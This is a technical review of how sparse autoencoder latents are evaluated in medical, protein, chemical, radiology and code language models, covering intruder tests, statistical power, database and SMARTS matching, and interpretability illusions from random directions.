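Medical coding means translating a hospital note into standard codes for the patient's diagnoses and treatments, which hospitals use for billing and reporting. Wu, Wu and Sun (*Beyond Label Attention*, 2024) trained two kinds of SAE on a language model that assigns these codes. The L1 SAE penalizes the total activation of its latents, while SPINE, an older design for word representations, pushes each activation toward 0 or 1. Both have 6,144 latents.

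The human raters were a licensed physician and a medical scientist trainee, both collaborators on the project. In each trial they saw five words from hospital notes, each with some surrounding text. Four were the words that activated a latent most strongly, and the fifth was a random word from elsewhere. The raters had to find the random word, and guessing would succeed 20% of the time.

They did the same task for four simpler ways of splitting up the model's activations:

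- individual neurons
- principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which activations vary most
- independent component analysis (ICA), which looks for statistically independent directions
- random directions, with every weight drawn from a normal distribution

OpenBioLLM-70B, a language model trained on medical text, also did the task, and on every latent and direction instead of a sample.

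| Source of the word groups | Physician and trainee | Medical language model |
|---|---|---|
| SPINE SAE | 56% | 44% |
| L1 SAE | 49% | 46% |
| ICA | 45% (40 trials) | 37% |
| Individual neurons | 45% | 39% |
| Random directions | 44% | 39% |
| PCA | 41% | 29% |
| Label attention | Not rated | 58% |

Wu and colleagues conclude that both SAEs are more distinctive than the unsupervised alternatives. The 44% for random directions is more striking, since those directions were not trained. If the raters guessed at random whenever they saw no theme, they saw one in about 30% of the groups from random directions, compared with 36% for the L1 SAE and 45% for SPINE.

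Every group in the last row belongs to a known code, because the groups come from label attention, a part of the coding model that scores how relevant each word is to each code. The language model still found the intruder only 58% of the time. Some of those groups are probably muddled, because label attention sometimes marks words such as "and" as evidence for a diagnosis. But the result also shows that the task was hard, so a score near 50% doesn't mean that half the latents are meaningless.

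### How much of the gap could be luck?

With 100 trials per condition, each human score has a standard error of about 5 points, and the difference between two scores has one of about 7:

√(0.49 × 0.51 / 100 + 0.44 × 0.56 / 100) = 0.070

The L1 SAE's lead of 5 points over random directions is therefore only 0.7 standard errors. If there were no true difference, a gap at least that large would appear in almost half of such studies. The 95% confidence interval runs from 9 points in favor of random directions to 19 points in favor of the SAE.

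SPINE's 12-point lead is 1.7 standard errors, with an interval from −2 to 26 points and a p-value of about .09. That is suggestive, but SPINE was the better of two SAEs, and pooling them gives a lead of 8.5 points with a standard error of about 6, which is also compatible with no difference.

These figures assume 100 trials in total for each condition. The paper says the experts "evaluated 100 samples each", which could also mean 100 per rater. If so, and if all 200 answers were independent, the standard error would fall to 5 points and SPINE's lead would be significant at 2.4 standard errors, but the L1 SAE's lead would still not be significant. The answers were probably not independent, since the published examples show both raters judging the same groups of words.

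A study needs about 270 trials per condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 12 points, and about 1,560 for a gap of 5 points.

The language model's scores are less noisy because it judged about 6,100 latents from each SAE and about 770 random directions. In its scores, the L1 SAE beats the random directions by 7 points and SPINE beats them by 5. The standard error is about 1.9 points, so neither lead is likely to be luck. The SAEs' word groups seem somewhat easier to tell apart, at least for a language model, but the advantage is much smaller than "human interpretable" in the paper's abstract suggests.

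The physician and trainee scored 3 to 12 points higher than the language model in all six conditions that both judged. The average lead of almost 8 points is too large to be luck, but it doesn't measure the value of medical training. The model, OpenBioLLM, also has a large medical vocabulary, and Wu and colleagues used a compressed version that may have performed worse than the original. No laypeople took part, so it is unknown whether people without medical training would also have scored 41% to 56%.

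The study reports no agreement statistic for its two raters, but the published examples give some idea of where they agreed. Both found a group of heart terms easy, with the abbreviation "avr" recurring and "laparoscopic", a word for abdominal surgery, standing out. In another group, neither saw an explicit medical theme, but both correctly picked the passage about a specific body part as the intruder, which suggests that the other four shared something more abstract. Neither could find a theme in a third group. One still picked the right word, and both said that the choice in such cases is essentially a guess.

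The raters may also have known which method they were judging, since the sample form in the appendix is titled "L1 Identification Survey Form". Knowing the method would not have helped them pick the right word, but a collaborator might try harder on the project's own SAE than on a baseline. Mixing all the conditions in one form would have prevented this.

### Why random directions produce recognizable groups

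A random direction can pick out related words because the language model has already placed them close together. The model represents each word in a note as a list of numbers, or a point in space. Mentions of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, probably lie near one another even in different notes, because the model has learned that they mean similar things.

A point's score along a direction is the sum of the point's coordinates, each multiplied by the direction's corresponding weight. With random weights of the kind used here, two points' scores typically differ by about the distance between the points. If two mentions of atrial fibrillation are 1 unit apart and two unrelated words are 10 units apart, the two mentions' scores will usually be within a unit or two of each other, while the unrelated words' scores will typically differ by about 10. So if one mention happens to score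 near the top, many of the others will too.

The four highest-scoring words in a large collection of notes will often be near-copies of each other. They may be repetitions of one term or words from the same standard passage, such as a list of medications. The intruder comes from a random place in the notes, so even a loose resemblance among the other four can be enough to identify it.

Wu and colleagues also used a separate language model to rate how similar the top four words are in meaning, and the results fit this account. The average similarity was 0.30 for the L1 SAE, 0.29 for SPINE, 0.24 for random directions and 0.23 for PCA. The groups from random directions were only slightly less coherent than those from the SAEs.

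Four top examples also show very little of how a random direction behaves on other words. Random weights give a positive score about as often as a negative one, so a random direction is active on roughly half of all words, far more than an SAE latent. A test that also sampled weaker activations would probably have separated the two much more clearly, because a theme shared by four nearly identical examples can't describe half the words in a hospital's records.

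The physician and trainee were therefore right to see medical themes in some of these groups. But those themes came from the way the coding model arranges its vocabulary, and they would have been there even if nobody had trained an SAE.

### Readable groups and the codes they affect

Two other tests in the same study, neither using human raters, separated the SAEs from random directions by a wide margin. One used uninformative words that the model's label attention highlights, such as "and", which it marks as important for the code for a wound infection after surgery. Wu and colleagues suspected that the model's representation of "and" had absorbed meaning from the words around it. They collected 12,891 such words and checked whether the latents active on each one were linked to the right code.

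To find a latent's codes, they removed its contribution from the model's activations and recorded which codes became less likely. A word counted as explained if its code was among the top ten for any of its strongly active latents. The L1 SAE explained 91% of the words, SPINE 89%, individual neurons 61%, and random directions 37%.

The other test measured side effects. Removing an L1 latent from the highlighted words greatly lowered the probability of the most likely code and changed the other codes by a total of 2.6. Removing a random direction had almost the same effect on the top code but disrupted the whole prediction, changing the other codes by a total of 388.

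The gap was 54 points in the first test and 5 and 12 points in the intruder task, which suggests that the two kinds of test measure largely different things. A judge can find the intruder if the strongest words share something, even if the latent has no connection to the code that the model assigns.

One SPINE latent shows where a physician's judgment could help. Its top words concern food, fluids, the emptying of the stomach, and pneumothorax, which is air trapped around a lung. They look unrelated, and their measured similarity is low. Raising the latent's activation makes the model predict acidosis, an excess of acid in the body. Wu and colleagues treat the latent as coherent because acidosis can accompany these conditions. A layperson can't assess that argument, and assessing it isn't part of the intruder task.

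### Blinded ratings of protein latents

Biologists can't read a protein's amino-acid sequence as fluently as physicians read hospital notes. In *From Mechanistic Interpretability to Mechanistic Biology*, Adams, Bai and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on ESM-2, a language model for proteins. The version published at the International Conference on Machine Learning adds a rating study that was not in the first preprint. Experts judged SAE latents and ESM-2 neurons without knowing which were which. They rated roughly 80% of the latents as interpretable, but only a small share of the neurons.

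If the true rates were 80% and 20%, even a study with only 25 latents and 25 neurons would detect the difference almost every time. The 80% figure is less certain because, without an answer key, it depends on how lenient the raters were. The blinding may also have been weak, as in Anthropic's 2023 comparison of latents and neurons, because raters can tell which items are neurons when the contrast is this clear.

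The study compares two kinds of unit rather than two kinds of rater, so the result can't be attributed to biological training. "Expert" could also mean a domain expert, a method expert or someone who is both. The authors came from a systems biology department and a biotechnology company, so both kinds of experience were available to them.

Individual neurons did far worse here than in the medical study, where they scored 45% and the SAEs scored 49% and 56%. The models and data differ, but the questions raters were asked probably explain part of the contrast. A rater asked whether a neuron is interpretable looks for one meaning that fits all the examples, so a neuron with several meanings fails. In the intruder task, the same neuron can pass if its four strongest examples share a meaning. The medical raters might have rated neurons and random directions much lower if the study had asked them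 whether each one was interpretable.

The raters of protein latents also saw more than strings of amino acid letters. Adams and colleagues built a viewer called InterProt, which lines up the sequences that most activate a latent and colors the matching parts of each protein's three-dimensional structure. If the colored part is always a coil, anyone can see that. With this display, a layperson might do well on an intruder task with proteins, but could do almost nothing with the letters alone.

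Identifying which coils activate a latent takes more knowledge. The coils are alpha helices, one of the standard shapes into which protein chains fold, and Adams and colleagues found no single latent for all of them. Some latents activate at the start of a helix, some only when the helix is buried inside the protein, and some only when it is long enough. Another responds strongly to the central helix of beta-lactamases, a family of enzymes, and only weakly to similar helices in other proteins. "Helix" would be a reasonable label for any of these latents, but it would be too broad to show what activates each one.

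Researchers can answer part of this question without a panel by comparing latents with existing records of what each part of a protein does, as *InterPLM* (2024) did. These records only help with patterns that biologists have already described. *Mechanistic interpretability of fine-tuned protein language models for nanobody thermostability prediction* looked for latents that track how well nanobodies, which are small antibody fragments, withstand heat. Some latents matched known causes of stability, such as bonds between sulfur atoms, while others pointed to amino acids that nobody had linked to stability before. The study notes that working out a latent's physical meaning still depends heavily on experts examining it by hand, as the researchers did here.

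### Labels for X-ray and tissue latents

Language models have done much of the feature labeling in medical imaging, even though specialist judgment should matter most there. In *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders*, Bouzid, Bannur and colleagues (2025) studied MAIRA-2, a model that writes reports on chest X-rays. GPT-4o labeled almost all of 16,384 latents, then tested each label by using it to predict where the latent would be active. It worked only from the text of the reports because earlier studies had questioned how reliably such general-purpose models read X-rays.

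Only 288 labels, or 1.8%, had an F1 score above 0.75, and 46% scored below 0.5, the level expected from guessing. It's impossible to tell from these scores whether the latents have no clear meaning or GPT-4o failed to find it. A latent that responds to a subtle shadow might look random to anyone who reads only the reports, particularly if the radiologist didn't mention the shadow. A few radiologists could help tell these cases apart by looking at the images for some of the low-scoring latents.

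The better labels had problems that a radiologist might be able to fix. They tended to be too broad, fitting most of the activating examples but also many others. Among the 61 labels with scores above 0.85, Bouzid and colleagues counted seven apparent repetitions. Two latents were both labeled as atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, and two others as a raised hemidiaphragm, which is one half of the diaphragm, the muscle under the lungs. The latents in each pair may be duplicates, or they may respond to different forms of the condition that GPT-4o described the same way.

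*An X-Ray Is Worth 15 Features* (Abdulaal, Fry and colleagues, 2024), an earlier chest X-ray project, used radiologists' existing reports instead of asking them to rate latents. For each latent, a language model summarized what the reports had in common for the images that activated the latent most. This method draws on a great deal of expert reading with little extra work. But the radiologists wrote about one patient's image at a time and never had to decide what a set of images shared. If most of the images show both an enlarged heart and a pacemaker, the reports will mention both, and the label may name the wrong one.

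Pathologists, who diagnose disease from tissue, also face the problem that some easily recognized patterns are useless. In *EXPOSE*, Witte, Lennartz and colleagues (2026) worked with images of prostate tissue, whose appearance depends on the scanner and on how a laboratory cut and stained the sample. They describe an earlier method in which experts picked out artifacts such as ink marks and staining faults so that the model could ignore them. They note that in most SAE work on pathology, choosing the relevant latents often depends on this kind of manual expertise.

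Witte and colleagues' own method automates part of the choice. Using images of the same tissue from two scanners, they trained a simple classifier to predict from the latents' activations which scanner produced an image. The latents with the most weight in this classifier carry information about the scanner, so they switched some of them off before training a second classifier to predict whether the cancer would return. The second classifier's predictions improved on images prepared in other ways.

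A pathologist doesn't have to judge whether a latent tracks the scanner, because the paired scans show this. Someone who knows what aggressive prostate cancer looks like still has to examine the images to tell whether any of the remaining latents reflects something about the tumor or some other quirk of the data.

### What subject knowledge can contribute

These studies suggest that subject knowledge can help a rater recognize the items, name the concept precisely, and know which concepts matter.

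The most basic use of expertise is recognizing terms. One of the SPINE latents responds to "atrial fibrillation", "afib" and "a fib". A physician recognizes these as the same diagnosis, but a person who doesn't know the abbreviation sees two or three themes. This knowledge isn't always necessary. In the trial with the heart terms, a layperson could have matched the repeated "avr" without knowing that it stands for a valve replacement. Many of the easiest trials in the medical study probably have repeated terms like this, so laypeople might have come closer to the experts than expected.

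The hardest trials may not favor specialists either. When the words had no theme, the physician and trainee said they were guessing, and a layperson can guess just as well. Any advantage should come mostly from the trials between these extremes, where the words share a medical meaning but look different. Averaging over all trials dilutes that advantage. If specialists did 30 points better on a third of the trials and no better on the rest, their overall lead would be only 10 points.

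An intruder task doesn't test whether a rater can name a feature precisely. A rater who thinks "something about the heart" can find the intruder as easily as one who thinks "replacement of the aortic valve". The difference appears when someone uses the label to predict activations on new text, especially on near misses such as a note about a different heart valve. Knowledge of the documents can matter as much as knowledge of medicine. In an earlier version of the medical SAE, a latent for depression was also active on the word "social". Several examples come from notes in which the heading "social history" directly follows a list of past illnesses that ends with depression. Someone who reads such notes every day would be less likely to conclude that the latent has to do with social isolation.

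Judging which concepts matter is a separate task, because a latent can be easy to recognize and name but of little clinical interest. One of the best-scoring labels for MAIRA-2, with an F1 of 0.93, describes the use of the word "however" in reports. A stain or an ink mark in a tissue image may be just as easy to recognize. A researcher can't determine from activations alone whether a model should depend on such a pattern. A specialist often can, and new data from another hospital can sometimes confirm the specialist's judgment.

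The existing panels don't measure any of these contributions separately. The medical study tested recognition but had no laypeople for comparison. The ratings of protein latents probably mixed recognition with naming, since a rater who calls a latent interpretable usually has some description in mind. The third contribution appears mainly in researchers' accounts of how they chose latents to study.

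The medical trials would be a convenient place to start separating knowledge of vocabulary from understanding of concepts. One group of laypeople could do the trials unchanged, another could do them with a glossary of abbreviations and technical terms, and a group of physicians could do them for comparison. If the glossary brought laypeople up to the physicians' level, the physicians' advantage on this task would be mostly vocabulary. All three groups could then write labels for the same latents, and the researchers could test each label on near misses. If the physicians' labels still predicted activations better, that would be evidence that physicians also understand the concepts more precisely.

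## Reference databases and rules used in place of specialists

Researchers can use specialists' knowledge without asking a specialist to look at each latent. Biologists have recorded what the parts of many proteins do, chemists have search patterns for groups of atoms, and programmers write tests that show whether code works. A computer can compare a latent's activations with any of these and apply the same rule to thousands of latents.

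### Matching latents to protein records

Swiss-Prot is a protein database whose entries human curators have reviewed. An entry can mark which amino acids form a domain (a section of the protein with its own structure or function), bind a metal or take part in a reaction. *InterPLM* compares 433 of these concepts with latents from a small version of ESM-2. For each amino acid, a latent counts as on if its activation exceeds a threshold. The match then depends on two measures:

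- Precision is the share of the latent's activations that fall inside the annotated concept.
- Recall is the share of the concept that the latent finds.

F1 combines them and is high only when both are high:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose Swiss-Prot marks ten domains of one type, each 100 amino acids long. A latent activates on two amino acids in each of eight domains, and on four amino acids outside the ten domains. Its precision is 16/20, or 0.80. It activates on only 16 of the 1,000 amino acids in the domains, so its recall is 0.016 and its F1 is 0.03. But it activates in eight of the ten domains, so if recall counts domains instead of amino acids, recall and F1 are both 0.80.

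*InterPLM* calculates recall by domain because a latent can identify a domain while responding to only a few of its amino acids. One of its latents responds to two positions in tyrosine recombinases, a family of enzymes that cut and rejoin DNA. On the 45 examples in the test set, this latent had perfect precision, but its recall was only 0.011 by amino acid, compared with 1.0 by domain.

With 10,240 latents per layer, the procedure tests about 4.4 million latent-concept pairs, each at five thresholds. Some would match by chance, so a pair counts only if its F1 exceeds 0.5 on one set of 25,000 proteins and again on another. The best layer had 2,548 matching latents, while no layer had more than 46 matching neurons. The latents covered 143 concepts, compared with 15 for the neurons.

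Automatic matching makes control experiments easy to run. When the researchers shuffled ESM-2's weights and trained new SAEs on the result, no latent matched a Swiss-Prot concept. This control separated the trained model from the shuffled one much more clearly than the control in the medical intruder task, where random directions scored almost as well as one of the SAEs. However, hundreds of latents from the shuffled model each closely tracked a single type of amino acid. If the list of concepts had included amino acid types, the shuffled model would have looked interpretable too.

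### How precise a matched label is

Counting domains makes the test lenient. A latent that activates at least once in every domain of a type has perfect recall, so it needs a precision of only one third to reach an F1 of 0.5, which means two thirds of its activations could fall outside those domains.

Three latents in *InterPLM* matched the beta barrels (barrel-shaped folds) of TonB-dependent receptors, a family of bacterial transport proteins, with F1 scores of 0.998, 0.793 and 0.611. The first is specific to these receptors, while the other two respond to beta barrels more broadly. If the third has perfect recall, its precision is about 0.44. A biologist who looked at its activations would probably call it a beta barrel latent, but the matching procedure labels it as a TonB-dependent receptor beta barrel.

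A label can also be too coarse. Three other latents respond to different parts of the binding site in kinases, enzymes that attach phosphate groups to other molecules. The researchers could tell them apart only by looking at where each one was active on the protein's structure.

### Language-model descriptions of protein latents

Fewer than 20% of the latents across ESM-2's layers match a Swiss-Prot concept. For a broader set of labels, *InterPLM* used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to describe each latent from information about 40 proteins, including their Swiss-Prot records and the amino acids where the latent was active. Claude then used the description to predict the latent's highest activation in each protein of a new set. Over 1,200 latents, the median correlation between predicted and measured values was 0.72.

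That is a good result for predicting which proteins activate a latent, but the test doesn't measure where in the protein the activation occurs. The description "tyrosine recombinases" would score well for the latent above even though it omits the latent's two positions. Claude also saw the new proteins' records, so it could recognize a family by name. The researchers left out latents with too few strongly activating proteins, which a specialist might also find hardest to describe.

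Descriptions now exist for a much larger model. *Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC* (Hu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5 agents annotated all 16,384 latents in a dictionary for ESMC, a protein language model from the research organization Biohub. Biohub's *ESMC 6B* page lists the original source as *Language Modeling Materializes a World Model of Protein Biology*, a 2026 preprint by Candido, Hayes and colleagues. Biohub's *ESMC SAE Overview* calls the descriptions "agent-generated" but doesn't name the language model or mention an expert audit. It also gives no error rate, so users can't tell from it how reliable the descriptions are.

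The completeness of the annotations is a reason for caution. Hu and colleagues list eleven categories, such as binding sites and structural motifs, that together contain 16,113 latents. That leaves at most 271, or 1.7%, for all other categories, including any for latents the agents could not interpret. *RumiFold* (2026), a study of a protein-folding model, trained its own dictionary of 16,384 latents on ESMC's activations and applied a Swiss-Prot rule that drew on more than 9,000 concepts but labeled only 21.3% of the latents.

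The two dictionaries are different, so the percentages aren't directly comparable. Some of the agents' descriptions probably capture real patterns that Swiss-Prot doesn't list, and others may be plausible descriptions of latents with no clear meaning. Giving the same agents latents from an untrained model would help show how common the second case is. In *RumiFold*, the Swiss-Prot rule labeled 1.1% of the latents in an untrained dictionary. If agents described most latents of this kind as confidently as those from the trained model, their confidence would be weak evidence that a latent has a clear meaning.

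Hu and colleagues used the ESMC latents to predict what kind of reaction an enzyme carries out, and were right for 78.9% of 974 test proteins. This doesn't validate the latents' descriptions, because the classifier used only the activations. The team also examined the latents most informative about each of seven broad enzyme classes, which is a more relevant check. For hydrolases, which use water to break chemical bonds, the description of the top latent mentions the catalytic triad, a set of three amino acids that carries out this reaction in many of them. This is encouraging, but the published chart shows only six latents per class, and they concern some of the best-studied parts of biochemistry.

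### Writing chemical concepts as search patterns

Chemistry has no equivalent of Swiss-Prot, but groups of atoms can be described precisely in SMARTS, a notation for search patterns. SMARTS is related to SMILES, the notation that chemical language models usually read, which writes a molecule's atoms and bonds as a line of text. The SMARTS pattern `N=[N+]=[N-]` describes an azide, three nitrogen atoms in a row with double bonds between them, a positive charge on the middle atom and a negative charge on the last. Software can find this pattern in the SMILES string `CCN=[N+]=[N-]` (ethyl azide) and mark the three nitrogens.

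*What Does a Chemical Language Model Know About Molecules?* (Kenneth, Adams and colleagues, 2026) compared latents from MolFormer with almost 5,000 SMARTS patterns. As in *InterPLM*, a match requires an F1 of at least 0.5 on two separate datasets. But for patterns that cover a group of atoms, a latent gets credit only if it is active on every atom in the group.

This can reverse the result. Suppose a latent is active on the middle nitrogen of every azide in the data and nowhere else. Under the *InterPLM* rule, the latent finds every azide and gets an F1 of 1.0. Under the rule of Kenneth and colleagues, it never covers a whole azide, so its recall and F1 for that pattern are 0. It could still match a narrower pattern for the middle nitrogen alone, and their library includes thousands of patterns for single atoms in particular surroundings. About half of the library came from listing atom neighborhoods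 in the data, so a match doesn't mean chemists have a name for the pattern.

In *Unveiling Latent Knowledge in Chemistry Language Models through Sparse Autoencoders*, Cohen, Hasson and Tanovic (2025) tested 14 functional groups, the groups of atoms that give molecules characteristic properties. The model they studied, SMI-TED, compresses each molecule into a single list of numbers. A match between a latent and a group therefore shows that the latent can identify molecules containing the group, but not which atoms it responds to.

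The F1 scores need a baseline because they depend on how common a concept is. If a share p of molecules contains the group, always answering yes gives a precision of p, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 2p / (1 + p). The table adds this baseline to five of the published results.

| Functional group | Share of molecules | F1 from always saying yes | Best neuron | Best latent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alkyl carbon | 88.3% | 0.938 | 0.938 | 0.945 |
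| Carbonyl | 51.2% | 0.677 | 0.735 | 0.745 |
| Hydroxyl | 39.6% | 0.567 | 0.654 | 0.838 |
| Thiol | 1.0% | 0.019 | 0.135 | 0.900 |
| Nitrate | 0.1% | 0.002 | 0.056 | 1.000 |

The score of 0.945 for alkyl carbon is barely better than what answering yes for every molecule would get. The results for thiols and nitrates are much stronger evidence that single latents can track chemical groups, though they may be somewhat inflated because Cohen and colleagues report the highest score from five rounds of testing.

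SMARTS can also narrow down which latents a person needs to inspect. Varadi, Marosi and Antal (2025), in *Circuits, Features, and Heuristics in Molecular Transformers*, say that inspecting latents by hand takes too long and "requires extensive domain expertise". Their software ranks latents by how much more active they are inside a chosen group than outside it, and a person then examines the top candidates. One latent they found this way responds to fluorine attached to an aromatic ring, but only weakly to fluorine elsewhere.

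None of these three studies reports a panel of chemists rating latents. Kenneth and colleagues say the lack of a standard list of concepts makes interpretation difficult. They call some of their interpretations preliminary and invite others to correct them through an online viewer.

A chemist might look for chemical meaning in some latents that respond to notation instead. Kenneth and colleagues used simple text rules to sort SMILES symbols into types such as atoms, bonds and parentheses. One latent responds to closing parentheses, and more strongly near the start of the string. Parentheses mark branches in SMILES, but their order depends on where the notation starts, not on the molecule. Someone studying drawings of the molecules could easily see a chemical theme that isn't there.

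### Program tests and bug fixes as labels for code

Tests provide an external standard for code. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Code Correctness in LLMs via Sparse Autoencoders*, Tahimic and Cheng (2025) had the language model Gemma-2-2b attempt short Python problems and counted a program as correct if it passed all three of the problem's tests. They then looked for latents whose activations differed between problems the model solved and problems it failed.

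Their best latent for incorrect code had an F1 of 0.821, which they call reliable error detection. But the model solved only 29.9% of the problems, so calling every program incorrect would give a slightly higher F1, about 0.824. Their latent for correct code had an F1 of only 0.504, which they treat as a failure, but it beat the 0.460 that calling every program correct would give.

The baseline may also explain why error detection seemed to improve as the model's output became more random. F1 rose to 0.986, the score that always answering "incorrect" would get if 97% of the programs failed.

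Another reason not to call this a latent for bugs is that Tahimic and Cheng measured activations at the end of the prompt, before the model had written any code. The latent can't have been responding to a mistake in the program. At most, it could track signs that the model was likely to fail.

Bug fixes allow a closer comparison because they provide two versions of the same function. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful for Java Function Bug Detection?*, Melo, Mamede and colleagues (2025) compared Java functions before and after a bug fix, selected the latents that changed most, and trained a random forest to combine them. Its best F1 was 0.89, but that score is for the whole classifier, so it doesn't show that any one latent represents bugs.

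The 0.89 also comes from a test set of about 36 functions, a fifth of a dataset with only 90 bugs. On another dataset, the best score was 0.67. Half of the functions in these datasets have bugs, so calling every function buggy would also score 0.67.

Melo and colleagues ranked latents by the average size of their change after a fix, ignoring its direction. A latent that rises after half of the fixes and falls after the other half can therefore rank highly, although it doesn't distinguish buggy code from fixed code. One of their examples is active where a program builds a web address, and the bug in that program is a misplaced slash. The latent could respond to this kind of mistake or to any code that builds addresses. A programmer could suggest near misses to separate the two, such as correct code that builds an address in a similar way.

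Neither study reports programmers rating latents. A parser, which identifies the grammatical parts of a program, could supply exact labels for loops, comments or variable names, much as the text rules do for SMILES. Those labels would be easier to interpret than "incorrect", which covers errors as different as a misread problem and a missing bracket.

### When the reference is wrong or incomplete

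Matching by rule is repeatable because anyone with the same data and thresholds gets the same score, and the standard comes from people who had no stake in the SAE. But the score is calculated as if the reference were complete, so a gap in the database can cause a correct latent to be marked wrong.

*InterPLM* found missing labels in Swiss-Prot. One latent responds to a single position in the Nudix box, a short pattern shared by a family of enzymes. Of the proteins that strongly activated it, only one had no Nudix label in Swiss-Prot, but InterPro, another database, lists a Nudix pattern in that protein. If the four stray activations in the ten-domain example belong to two domains that the curators missed, then adding those labels raises precision to 1.0, makes recall 10 out of 12, and raises F1 from 0.80 to 0.91, with no change in the latent.

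Problems caused by combinations of concepts are harder to fix. Kenneth and colleagues suggest that MolFormer has latents for pairs of atoms rather than separate latents for amides and carboxylic acids. A carbon-oxygen double bond and a carbon-nitrogen bond together indicate an amide, while the same double bond and a carbon-oxygen single bond indicate an acid. A search for one latent per group would miss these combinations.

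*Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas and colleagues, 2026) matches each concept to a small set of latents, using a search that counts the concept as present if any latent in the set is active. This works when different latents cover different examples of a concept, but identifying an amide requires both of its latents to be active at once.

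The opposite problem is a single direction with several meanings. The interpretability company Goodfire has published charts of directions in ESMC. The charts sort the amino acids that activate each direction into groups and label each group separately. Goodfire says these labels describe co-occurrence and are "not causal claims".

Klotz and colleagues warn more generally that a latent can match a concept because it responds to something that usually appears alongside it. They therefore made pairs of images that differ in one attribute, such as whether a bird's belly is plain or striped, and checked whether the matched latents changed as expected. Larger dictionaries matched the annotations better but tended to do worse on this test. They match better partly because there are more latents to choose from, so Klotz and colleagues subtract the score of an untrained SAE of the same size.

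Chemists can make similar pairs of molecules by changing one group of atoms. Researchers can also change the latent and see how the molecule changes. Cohen and colleagues switched off a latent that matched carbonyl groups, and in their example the model rebuilt the molecule with a carbon chain in place of the carbonyl group. This is better evidence that the latent encodes the group than its F1 of 0.745, which is not far above the baseline.

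### Latents that match nothing

Most protein latents have no match, and the score doesn't show why. A latent may be meaningless, combine with others, or respond to something real that nobody has annotated. Claude's description of one *InterPLM* latent identifies a hexapeptide beta helix, a repeating structure that has no Swiss-Prot annotation and appears in proteins with very different functions. A different reference can match some of these latents. *Interpreting Latent Protein Language Model Features with Geometric Annotations* (2026) examines whether some latents correspond to the local shape of the protein, which researchers can measure without a curator's label.

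Unmatched latents can also be the most tempting to overinterpret. Cohen and colleagues describe one that is active for three compounds that all act on opioid receptors. Two are close chemical relatives, and the third looks quite different. All three share a structure that also occurs in 247 other molecules, so that structure alone can't explain the latent. Cohen and colleagues suggest that the model has learned something related to the compounds' effect on the body.

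The evidence for this is weak, though it would be a more interesting discovery than another nitrate latent. The researchers found this latent by searching for the one whose compounds shared the most known biological targets. With thousands of latents to search, a group of three compounds could stand out by chance. A medicinal chemist could say whether the third compound resembles the others in a way the similarity score doesn't capture. They could also name other opioid compounds that should activate the latent if the explanation is right.

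Biologists could do something similar with unmatched protein latents. Because some themes may look convincing by chance, researchers could mix in latents from the shuffled version of ESM-2 without telling the biologists which are which. If the biologists found meaning equally often in both sets, their explanations would be weak evidence of what ESM-2 has learned. If they found it mostly in the latents from the trained model, Swiss-Prot's list would be missing much of what the model represents.

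## Whether expertise helps raters reject false patterns

Biologists who find meaning in latents from a shuffled model would be making a mistake that any rater can make, because people readily see a theme in almost any handful of examples. This spurious coherence comes partly from the rater and partly from the choice of examples, the dataset and the input itself.

### One neuron with three themes

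In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) ran 624,712 sentences from four collections through the language model BERT. They then looked at the ten sentences from each collection that most activated a given neuron in the last layer.

For neuron 221, the top sentences from the question website Quora were questions about the meaning of songs. In one set of Wikipedia passages, the top sentences described historical events and began with a date. In a collection of novels, they were about people taking things out of pockets and briefcases. Someone who had seen only one of these collections could have confidently given the neuron a label that didn't fit the other two. The neurons in the study had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across the four collections.

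The researchers did the annotation themselves, with six annotators in total and two for each set of ten sentences. The annotators knew which collection a set came from, but not whether its sentences were top activating examples or chosen at random. Some of the top examples came from random directions in BERT's activations instead of neurons. The last column of the table counts the two annotators' answers separately.

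| Source of the ten sentences | Sets | Both saw a pattern | One did | Neither did | Share of "yes" answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 25 | 20 | 2 | 3 | 84% |
| Random directions | 33 | 27 | 6 | 0 | 91% |
| Random sentences | 29 | 4 | 11 | 14 | 33% |

Random directions looked at least as meaningful as neurons, much as they did to the physician and trainee who judged words from hospital notes. The cause is probably the same, since the top ten sentences in any direction are often close neighbors. In support, Bolukbasi and colleagues found that top sentences were closer to being each other's nearest neighbors when annotators had seen a pattern than when they had not.

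The theme changes between datasets because each one is narrow. A simple classifier could usually identify a sentence's dataset from BERT's activations, so the four datasets occupy different regions of the activation space. The furthest point in a given direction therefore lies in a different part of the space for each dataset. Unusual sentences also recur across neurons. One Quora question about a Snoop Dogg lyric was in the top ten for 56 of the 768 neurons. But the illusion persisted when the researchers left out the most unusual 10% of sentences.

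The number of patterns reported also depended partly on the annotator. One reported 23 patterns in 40 sets and another reported 40 in 25, although the annotators were colleagues on one project with the same definition of a pattern. They didn't all judge the same sets, so the material may explain part of the difference.

BERT has some directions with a stable meaning. For 1.9% of the neuron-word pairs the researchers checked, the word's frequency rose or fell steadily across the neuron's range in all four collections, which would almost never happen by chance. Reading the top ten sentences is a poor way to find these directions, because a sentence usually involves several concepts and its neighbors may share one that the direction doesn't represent.

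Activating examples also can't show where a latent fails to activate. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) tested latents on newly generated passages meant to activate them. Eight latents had an automated interpretability score above 0.9 but a sensitivity of zero. For three of the eight, the test may have caused the zero, because the generated passages began with the text that was supposed to trigger the latent. The other five look interpretable to anyone who sees only activating text, even a subject expert.

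### Latents from networks that have learned nothing

A pattern can also be real even if the network didn't learn it. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to about 7 billion parameters. They compared each trained model with versions that had random weights. A language model wrote labels for 100 latents per SAE and used them in the fuzzing test, with no human raters.

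The trained and random networks got similar scores, much closer to each other than to those of a control in which the trained model received meaningless input. A language model normally represents each token by a fixed list of numbers, called its embedding. In the control, the researchers replaced the embedding with new random numbers every time the token appeared, so nothing in the input identified the token.

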